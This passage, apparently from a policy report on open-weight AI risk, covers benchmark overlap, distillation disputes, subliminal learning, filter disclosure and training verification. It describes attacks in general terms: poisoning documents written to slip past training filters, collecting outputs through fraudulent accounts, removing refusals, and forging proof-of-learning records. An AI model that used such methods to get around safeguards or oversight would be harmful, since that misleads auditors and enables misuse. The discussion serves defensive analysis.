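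Dropping all 300 questions can understate the risk, because someone who wants a dangerous answer doesn't care whether the model worked it out or memorised it. Whether a question should count depends on how the overlap arose. A model trained on the test's answer key may have learned only that the answer to question 212 is C, but one trained on the textbook page behind the question has probably learned the fact and can use it elsewhere. With the corpus open, the analyst can look up each match and decide whether to count it.

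In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case of this effect, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before 2021 but none of a set of newer ones. They list three ways overlap happens: developers scrape tests from the web, test writers build questions from pages already in the corpus, and companies store the questions testers send to their services and later train on them.

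Few developers report how much their training data overlaps with test data. Zhang and colleagues checked the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found enough information about overlap for nine. Four had open training data, so anyone could measure the overlap, and the developers of the other five had published their own figures and methods. This was a low standard, because the team didn't assess the quality of the methods. None of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index met the index's stricter standard for reporting overlap.

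### Tests that don't need the corpus

A tester who controls the questions can avoid most of this problem. Questions written after a model's training ended can't be in its corpus, and questions that the tester keeps private are unlikely to be. But new questions lose this advantage once developers train on more recent data, which may include them, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private ones. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are private anyway.

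Outsiders can also look for overlap. Some test authors put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Another method checks whether a model has memorised the order of a test's questions. Zhang and colleagues regard these methods as useful checks on a developer's figures but poor substitutes for them. A developer can strip out canaries or fine-tune a model so that it doesn't reveal its training data, and the statistical methods may miss a test that appeared only a few times.

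The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much a tester can learn without any training data. V4 looked roughly level with leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but did worse on some others, including a partly private reasoning test and held-out software tasks. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

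The difference between results on the two sets of benchmarks could be due to overlap with the training data, or to DeepSeek choosing benchmarks on which V4 does well. An analyst can use the held-out results to estimate V4's capability without knowing which explanation is right, but would need the training corpus to judge whether to believe DeepSeek's next set of scores.

### Tracing an answer to its source

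An open corpus also lets people look for the source of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from Ai2 that compares answers from its OLMo models with everything the models trained on. The largest of these models at the time trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Tracing an average answer of about 460 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

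The search is fast because the team builds an index beforehand. They treat the corpus as one long string of tokens, start an entry at every position, and sort the entries alphabetically, as in a dictionary. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other. A search finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion entries. If the full phrase isn't there, the search ends where it would have been, and the neighbouring entries show the longest opening part of the phrase that occurs in the corpus.

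The tool looks for the longest exact matches starting at each point in an answer. It keeps those made of the most unusual words, since a match for a phrase like "in the middle of the" reveals little. It then displays up to ten documents for each match. In one example, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched a line of dialogue to fan fiction about hobbits.

An analyst could use this tool to compare a model with a search engine, one of the usual baselines for marginal risk. Suppose a model gives an unusual and worrying laboratory instruction, and the tool finds the same sentence on a web page in the corpus. If an ordinary search also finds that page, the model adds little access to the instruction, though it may still make the instruction easier to follow. The model adds more access if the page is no longer online.

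A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. In another of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem and wrote a calculation that appears word for word in its post-training data. But any model that had learned the formula would write the same line. The model might also have learned the formula from hundreds of other documents, so deleting the matching one would have made no difference. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train the model again without the document, as in the filtering experiments, or use mathematical estimates of each document's influence, which require too much computation at this scale.

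A failure to find a match also means little, because a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* does badly on code when someone has renamed the variables. Each new name breaks the exact match into short fragments that many documents share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source highly.

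### Models trained on other models' answers

Data provenance, the record of where data came from, can change both the baseline and the score. The clearest case is distillation, which Toner (2026) describes in testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Companies routinely distill their own models. Developers of open models also use distillation, including Ai2 for Olmo 3, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

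On the invented index of yearly harm, a closed release gave 103 and an open one 108, so publishing the weights added 5. But if rivals can train an open-weight model on the closed model's answers (distillation) and publish it within the year, harm under the closed release might be 106, and publishing the original weights would add only 2. An estimate that ignores distillation therefore makes the closed release look safer than it is.

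Distillation also affects forecasts of which other models will be available. A developer may argue that its release adds little risk because a similar open model will appear within six months anyway. If the likely developer of that model relies mostly on distilling a closed US model, and the US company cuts off access, the six months could become a year or more.

In 2026 this became an international dispute. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In April, a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA,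 the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of that month.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including US companies. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

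For marginal risk, the important disagreement is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports both views. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The review found clear individual cases of distillation. In one, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

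Outsiders can't settle the larger argument while companies keep their training data secret, so they guess. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.AI didn't respond to a request for comment. An honest summary on the EU's template would at least narrow the dispute by naming any teacher models, but it wouldn't show how much GLM-5.2 gained from them.

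Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards. Anyone can test GLM-5.2's safeguards directly, whether or not Z.AI distilled it from another model. CAISI found that it would help an AI agent develop cyber exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did.

### Traits in harmless-looking data

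A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's habits from unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment, which follows work by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. The student then often chooses cats when asked for its favourite animal.

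This matters for disclosure because neither a person nor an ordinary filter would find anything wrong with the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that standard audits of training data would miss the signal. It also reports traces of the signal in how the data shifts a model's weights, which might one day help auditors.

It is much less clear how often this happens outside experiments. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one of their tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward it did so in 50%, but only if the researchers kept the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights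 instead of a small adapter.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on the last point. They found the effect in a small model after training all of its weights, and also between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, where it was far weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students did, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

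Tang and colleagues gave two teacher models almost equally strong preferences but placed the relevant sentences at different points in the teachers' training documents. One teacher passed on its preference much more strongly than the other. An analyst therefore cannot predict what a teacher's students will inherit from testing its behaviour alone, and would also need to know something about the teacher's training data.

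These experiments transferred preferences for animals, trees and colours, and nothing in them suggests that hazardous knowledge can be transferred through lists of numbers. The more plausible worry is that a student model could pick up tendencies, such as a readiness to go along with harmful requests. Someone checking for this may learn more from the name of the teacher model than from the synthetic text, especially if teacher and student share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent in that case.

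### Testing the worst case directly

The strongest alternative to studying the corpus is to modify a model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

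| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
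| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Hacking contests and simulated networks | Level or worse | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for stronger precautions.

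OpenAI's tests are much better evidence about misuse than a list of data sources would have been. They cover the model that attackers could make as well as the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI states the baselines. But the cybersecurity tests don't compare the model with other open-weight models, so the conclusion about marginal risk over existing open models rests on the biology tests. To represent a misuser who had defeated every safeguard, those tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. Real misusers of a closed model also have to avoid monitoring and bans, so the comparison probably understates the risk that open weights add.

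Overlap could also affect the rivals' scores, because the test on protocol errors uses public questions and the rivals' training data is secret. Nobody outside those companies can rule out that their models trained on some of the questions. Scientists wrote the troubleshooting test from protocols that aren't online, which makes overlap unlikely, and gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals on it. Overlap may not explain the difference between the two tests, since they also measure different skills. If it does, the rivals were a weaker baseline than they seemed, and gpt-oss added more than the other tests suggest.

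The results are also dated. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the lag in cyber capabilities was four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The 2026 lag was shorter on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. AISI needed no training data to measure the lag, and it can repeat the tests whenever a new model appears.

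### What the corpus adds to direct tests

An analyst with a week to judge a release would learn more from fine-tuning the model than from reading its corpus. In July 2026, a group of researchers and two organisations made a stronger case for disclosure in a brief defending California's AB 2013 against xAI's appeal. They listed hidden problems with training data, including benchmark overlap, and wrote that these "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This is true of published scores on public tests, but too strong when a tester can write new questions.

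Disclosure helps more with explaining results, such as gpt-oss doing no worse at biology after OpenAI had halved some of its biology data. Outsiders can't check whether the data OpenAI kept covered the same facts as the data it removed, because they can't see either. The explanation affects the next estimate, because removing more data might still reduce the model's biology ability if the facts were duplicated, but even thorough filtering might not if the model inferred them from general science.

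Reading the corpus could also suggest abilities to test for. The gpt-oss study covered two areas of risk, and an analyst who found an unexpectedly large collection of manuals for industrial control systems would have a reason to add a third. Predicting the model's abilities from the corpus is much harder, so reading it can't replace testing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that no theory yet predicts which abilities will emerge from a given body of training data, and that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered fragments. A corpus with no dangerous documents could therefore still produce a model with a dangerous skill.

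The effect of the missing data is the hardest part of the gpt-oss estimate for outsiders to check. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for instance on the documents that OpenAI's filters removed, might have raised the model's abilities beyond what they measured, but they didn't try it. Anyone can download gpt-oss and fine-tune it on other material. Only someone with the removed documents can test their effect, and a general description of the filter wouldn't be enough.

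Even with access to the data, outsiders may not be able to repeat every part of an estimate. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's methods before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI showed it a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and adopted nine of its 17 recommendations. But one of METR's most urgent requests was for the criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them. An outsider with the weights, the full corpus and the removed documents could therefore reproduce every score and still not know how close the model had come to the "High" threshold.

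## Disclosures that can help an attacker

Outsiders could check the gpt-oss estimate much more thoroughly if they had the documents that OpenAI's filters removed, but misusers could use the same documents to try to put the missing knowledge back into the model. On the invented index, a good filter lowered the yearly harm from an open release from 108 to 104. If the developer then published everything the filter had removed, that disclosure could raise the harm again by as much as 4 points.

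Once a model's weights are released, whether a disclosure adds risk depends on whether the information is already public, how much effort it saves an attacker, and whether it would help defenders more than attackers. The answers differ for hazardous data, filter details and the make-up of a corpus.

### The documents a filter removes

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues released their models, the code for their filter, and the full unfiltered training data, about 499 million documents. "In an abundance of caution", they did not separately release the documents that the filter picked out. Those documents are all in the public download, but they are not labelled there.

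A more precise filter does less damage to the corpus, but the set of documents it removes is more useful to an attacker because a larger share of them are relevant. The strong filter, which used only keywords, removed about 35 million pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tested the keywords on a set in which about a third of the documents contained dual-use biology. The keywords caught 98% of those documents, but only 44% of everything they flagged was on target. That share would be lower in ordinary web text, where dual-use biology is much rarer. A more selective version of the filter removed just under 4 million documents.

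Stronger safeguards also make a ready-made collection of text more useful to an attacker, because it saves more work when the attacker needs more text. The suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested forced an attacker to use 20 times as much medical text as document filtering did.

Even if a developer withholds the data it filtered out, anyone with the unfiltered data and a working filter can recover it. The full filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 high-end AI chips. At the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $11,500, compared with less than $100 for the fine-tuning. An attacker wouldn't need to sort the whole corpus, so publishing the filtered-out data would save them less than $11,500, but the saving could still exceed the cost of the fine-tuning.

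In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues say they could be "relatively transparent" because they filtered for proxy knowledge, which is not unsafe in itself. If the removed documents were dangerous, withholding them would do almost nothing if the unfiltered corpus and the filter were both public, because an attacker could run the filter to find them. An attacker could also find them by comparing the corpus before and after filtering, if both versions were published.

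Withholding the removed documents limits what other researchers can study. They can still check the main result by comparing the filtered and unfiltered models. But unless they first reconstruct the set of removed documents, they can't read a sample to count the harmless papers, or restore one subject at a time to learn which documents mattered.

Maiwald and colleagues held back more. They did not publish their protein models, the filtered and withheld data, or the fine-tuning code. Yet all their sequences came from public sources, and the paper gives the rules for sorting them. The unpublished data would save an attacker some time but supply nothing new, while anyone who wants to check the results has to pay for the pretraining again. Withholding the data therefore doesn't seem worthwhile, though withholding the models they had retrained on viral proteins is easier to defend.

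Disclosing a whole corpus of ordinary web text is less worrying than disclosing a collection of hazardous documents sorted out from it, because the text is already online and the hazardous part is hard to find. The exception is a corpus that includes hazardous material that was not previously public, such as unpublished laboratory results. The labelled examples that developers use to train a filter also need care, since they are a small sorted collection of this kind. Researchers must apply for access to the labelled biology papers behind the WMDP test, even though these are only proxies for dangerous material.

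Deleting the removed documents would prevent a leak, but a developer may have a use for them. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company with a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one, made by training the removed documents back in. The company would have to guard those documents for as long as it kept them.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A developer of biological models can't protect the data it left out of training by staying quiet about it, because most of that data is in public databases. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

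Pannu co-wrote a proposal to control the data at its source. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues for this approach. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

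| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
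| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues want these environments to block the export of weights trained on high-hazard data, which would prevent anyone from releasing those weights openly.

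The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. Open data speeds up discovery and lets scientists reproduce one another's work. Bloomfield and colleagues add that governments should be wary of limiting free expression. Narrow limits are also cheaper, because secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive to run.

The rules would cover only newly created data. This is realistic because nobody can take back data that people have already downloaded, but the viral sequences that restored capabilities in Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models would remain public. The rules would help most by covering future experiments, especially those that link a change in a virus to a change in how it behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need this kind of data to acquire the most worrying skills. They acknowledge that some models already predict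 viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models can learn enough that way.

The evidence on how narrow the controls can be is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, their model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that a model can't easily make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. But Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on some excluded viruses also improved its performance on their close relatives. Controls on a single virus would therefore probably do little if data on the rest of its family stayed open.

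If controls on access to dangerous data worked, they could make open weights easier to justify. Filtering lowers marginal risk only when the removed data is hard to get, and no developer can ensure that on its own. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would reduce concern about releasing models openly.

Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would run the system in the United States. Scientists would use objective rules to classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body, and the rules would also bind privately funded laboratories. Other countries would eventually have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily. According to the summary of the podcast episode *Why Data Governance Is the Key to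 AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), most of the high-tier data comes from the United States, so American rules could achieve a good deal before other countries followed.

### The COVID-19 objection

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments began an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used the data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

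To allow for outbreaks, the *Science* article recommends expert panels that could lift the proposal's restrictions when public health measures depend on real-time data. The blog post argues that this exception would be hardest to use when it mattered most, because in January 2020 a panel would have had to judge an unfamiliar virus before anyone knew how far it would spread. Its author still supports the framework and treats this as an implementation problem.

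The objection is weaker for the genome than for the later experiments. The bare sequence of a new virus would probably count as BDL-1, so researchers would have managed, logged access without needing approval for each use. Governments could also accredit vaccine makers and major laboratories in advance. That would not help a small hospital laboratory that governments had overlooked, and in January 2020 nobody knew which laboratories would matter.

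An automatic trigger would provide the exception the blog post calls for, one that does not wait for bureaucratic deliberation. But it would sometimes release hazardous data for an outbreak that soon dies out, and officials can't withdraw the data afterwards, just as a developer can't withdraw weights. Given how quickly vaccine design began in 2020, that may be a risk worth taking for the lower tiers, but it is much harder to accept for BDL-4, where the data concerns variants more dangerous than the natural virus.

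### Details of a filter

Zingg and colleagues cite earlier studies indicating that an attacker who knows how a training-data filter works can design harmful data that evades it and enters the corpus, a form of data poisoning. They find this particularly concerning because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases the weights.

An attacker can poison a finished model by altering its weights and reposting them, which requires no knowledge of the filter. Planted documents can affect only models that haven't been trained yet, so publishing a finished model's filter puts later models at risk only if the developer reuses it. OpenAI, for example, reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. Even when a filter is reused, an outside attacker controls only a small fraction of the training data and doesn't know whether the developer will collect the planted documents.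 Someone who only wants to know what a filter missed doesn't need its details, because anyone with the weights can test the model.

Secrecy about filters also has drawbacks. Researchers can improve a published filter, and regulators can audit it. The public also has an interest in knowing a filter's purpose. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress information. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and filters that use a model can remove whole viewpoints. If a developer keeps even the subject of its filter secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the filter removed virology or political content.

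A developer can describe a filter well without releasing a working copy. *Deep Ignorance* prints a random sample of 100 of its filter's 6,178 keywords and gives the filter's error rates, so a reader can judge how broad the filter is and how much it misses. The full list would add little to that judgement, but it would help someone write a document that avoids every keyword. That risk matters little for proxy knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues published their code anyway. A developer that filters for real hazards and plans to reuse the filter has a good reason to publish only a sample.

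### The make-up of the corpus

An attacker can use a breakdown of the corpus by language to find where safety training is thin. According to Zingg and colleagues, this weakness probably arises because a model may know a less common language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise that the request is harmful. They conclude that openness currently favours attackers, because a developer may have to retrain a model to fix a weakness reliably, while attackers can keep using the old copy.

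That argument is strong for open weights, but much weaker for disclosing the data's make-up once the weights are public. Someone with the weights can easily remove the model's refusals in any language, or try different languages to find ones that work. A table of each language's share of the training data saves that person very little work. The table could be more useful against a closed model from the same developer, if the two models share training data, because outsiders can't fine-tune the closed model's weights directly.

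Defenders gain more from the breakdown than attackers do. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that safety examples in more languages reduce the problem, and outsiders who can see the gap can help write them. A hospital or school that plans to use the model in one of these languages would also know to test it more carefully. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has little reason to hide its language shares. If the developer also has a closed model with the same gap, it could fix that model before publishing the shares.

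### What to publish and what to restrict

Most of what an analyst needs to judge a filter is safe to publish. The case for restricting access applies only to items that contain hazardous material, make it easier to find, or help someone get past a filter still in use.

| Information | Publish or restrict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer used a filter, and on what subject | Publish | An attacker learns little, and the public can see what the developer chose to remove |
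| Share of documents removed | Publish | A percentage doesn't identify any document |
| Measured effect on the model, and the filter's error rates | Publish | Anyone with the weights can test the model, and overall error rates don't show which documents got through |
| Shares of languages and broad subjects | Publish, after fixing any closed model with the same gap | Defenders can fill gaps that attackers could find by testing |
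| Full keyword list and working classifier | Restrict while in use, if the target is a real hazard | They could help someone evade the filter or sort a corpus |
| Labelled examples of hazardous text | Restrict | They are already sorted |
| Removed documents, or a list of their titles or web addresses | Restrict if hazardous | A list can save nearly as much searching as the documents |
| New pathogen data at BDL-1 or above | Restrict according to level | It may exist nowhere else |

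Some reasons for restriction last longer than others. Once a developer has replaced a filter, the old keyword list is of little use for poisoning the next model, though it could still help someone sort an old corpus. The removed documents remain useful to an attacker for as long as people can download the filtered model.

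## Checking that a disclosure is true and complete

A disclosure helps an analyst only if it is true. Suppose a developer trains a model on everything it has collected, then filters the corpus and publishes only the filtered version with the weights. An analyst who believes the disclosure would estimate yearly harm on the invented index at 104, the figure for a well-filtered model, when it is really 108. The false disclosure makes the estimate worse without changing the risk.

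Zingg and colleagues argue that users can't rule this out even for the most open models. Their thesis is that users still have to trust a developer who publishes the weights, data and pipeline, because outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the weights came from running that pipeline on that data.

### Why open models differ from open-source software

Arguments for open models often draw an analogy to open-source software, but Zingg and colleagues give four reasons why the analogy fails. With open-source software, anyone can read the source code, build the program from it, and compare the result bit by bit with the program the developer distributes.

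**Nobody can repeat the training exactly.** Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order of addition varies with the hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), differences this small can lead two runs of the same configuration to meaningfully different models. Very few outsiders could afford to retrain a model, and if one did and got different weights, the developer might still have been honest.

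**Models are hard to patch.** A software fix usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through an automatic updater. Fixing a model reliably may require retraining it, because lighter methods such as unlearning tend only to hide the fault. There is also no standard way to send the fix to people who run the model offline or have modified their copies.

**The harm can fall on people who don't run the model.** A company installs a security patch to protect itself, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a safer version, and the victims remain at risk even if other users install it.

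**People can't read data or weights the way they read code.** Programmers write code so that others can follow it, but a frontier model's training data is too large to inspect in depth, and nobody can work out from the weights how the model will behave in every case.

The claim about repeating the training is the most likely to become outdated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, describes deterministic training software that loses little speed, so rounding need not prevent exact repetition even at the frontier. But DeepSeek keeps its corpus secret, so outsiders can't repeat the training. An outside checker would also usually need to match the run on different machines, which is harder than repeating it on the same ones.

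### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can record the hash of its corpus on a public, timestamped ledger before training starts. Anyone who later receives the corpus can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

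This also works for secret corpora. A developer could publish the hash now and show the data only to a regulator next year, and the regulator would know that nobody had changed the data since.

The hash doesn't show that the developer trained on the file, though. Zingg and colleagues suggest also using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers, to pick which documents go into training and in what order. Because the draw would skip some documents, a developer that wanted to plant material would have to plant more of it, which would make it easier to find. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer trained on the documents drawn.

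### Proving where the weights came from

Researchers have proposed several ways to tie weights to data.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What it can prove | Whom outsiders must trust | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Data, settings and saved copies of the weights | That training plausibly passed through those copies | The developer, because forgery is possible | No firm limit, but weak at any size |
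| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Commitments to the data and weights, and a mathematical proof | That the declared training on that data produced the weights | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | Small networks |
| Verifiable training | Data, code, saved copies and a hash for each step | That the steps people have replayed are genuine | Whoever replays the other steps, and the maker of the replay software | 1.6 billion weights |
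| Attested training | A report signed by secure hardware | That particular code ran on particular data and produced the weights | The hardware maker | Small models and fine-tuning |

#### Proof-of-learning

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and gives them to a checker, along with the training settings and the data in the order it was used. The checker reruns training between some of the saved copies and accepts the record if each result is close enough to the next copy. Rounding makes reruns differ slightly, so the checker has to allow a margin of error, which a forger can exploit. The method's inventors had argued that forging a record for a stolen model would take as much work as training it. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, report that later work refuted this, and conclude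 that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added another test. For a short time after a model trains on some text, it predicts that text unusually well. If a saved copy of the model doesn't do this for the documents the developer says it had just used, the record is probably false. The test caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But it can show that the declared documents were used without detecting that the developer mixed in others, which is the more worrying kind of lie. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the checker must see the confidential data, weights and code, and that the method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where much of the data is created during training.

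#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that its weights came from running a given procedure on the dataset with a given hash, while keeping both the weights and the dataset secret. This would be ideal if it weren't so slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. A language model may need 80,000 steps. At that rate the proof would take more than two years, and each step of a language model involves far more arithmetic than a step of the image network.

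Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving a finished model's test performance instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, the proof takes 131 seconds. This could be useful for a closed model, but anyone can run the test directly on an open-weight one. The proof also doesn't cover which data went into the model.

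#### Replaying a training run

Verifiable training fixes the order of every calculation so that a different machine can reproduce a step exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a copy of the weights every 100 steps. Anyone can start from one of these copies, replay a step on an ordinary processor or graphics card, and check whether the hash matches the published one.

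Replaying the whole run would take a single high-end chip more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. Suppose the developer had added one undeclared document to each of 250 randomly chosen steps out of the 80,957. An auditor who replayed ten random stretches of 100 steps, which would take one chip about two weeks, would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one of the altered steps. If the developer had altered only one step, the chance would be about 1%.

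Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times slower than it would be with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth of the text that Ai2 used for its similar-sized OLMo 2 model, and Open-1B does worse than OLMo 2 on most tests. Gensyn's proprietary software library makes the results match, so auditors partly rely on the company they are auditing. The published run covers only pretraining, so a developer that turned the model into a chatbot would have to make the later training replayable too.

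*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with much less overhead. It records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, chains the records together so that nobody can alter one later, and replays a few random steps while training continues. For a model with 2 billion weights, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. An outsider can then ask whether a particular item was used in training. The developer of an open-weight model could, for example, let people check for test questions without publishing its corpus.

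A small program on the developer's own machines certifies the records, and the saving depends on the large assumption that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult, which is a much weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof. A company with a lot to hide would also have plenty of engineers who could try to get around the disguise.

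#### Secure hardware

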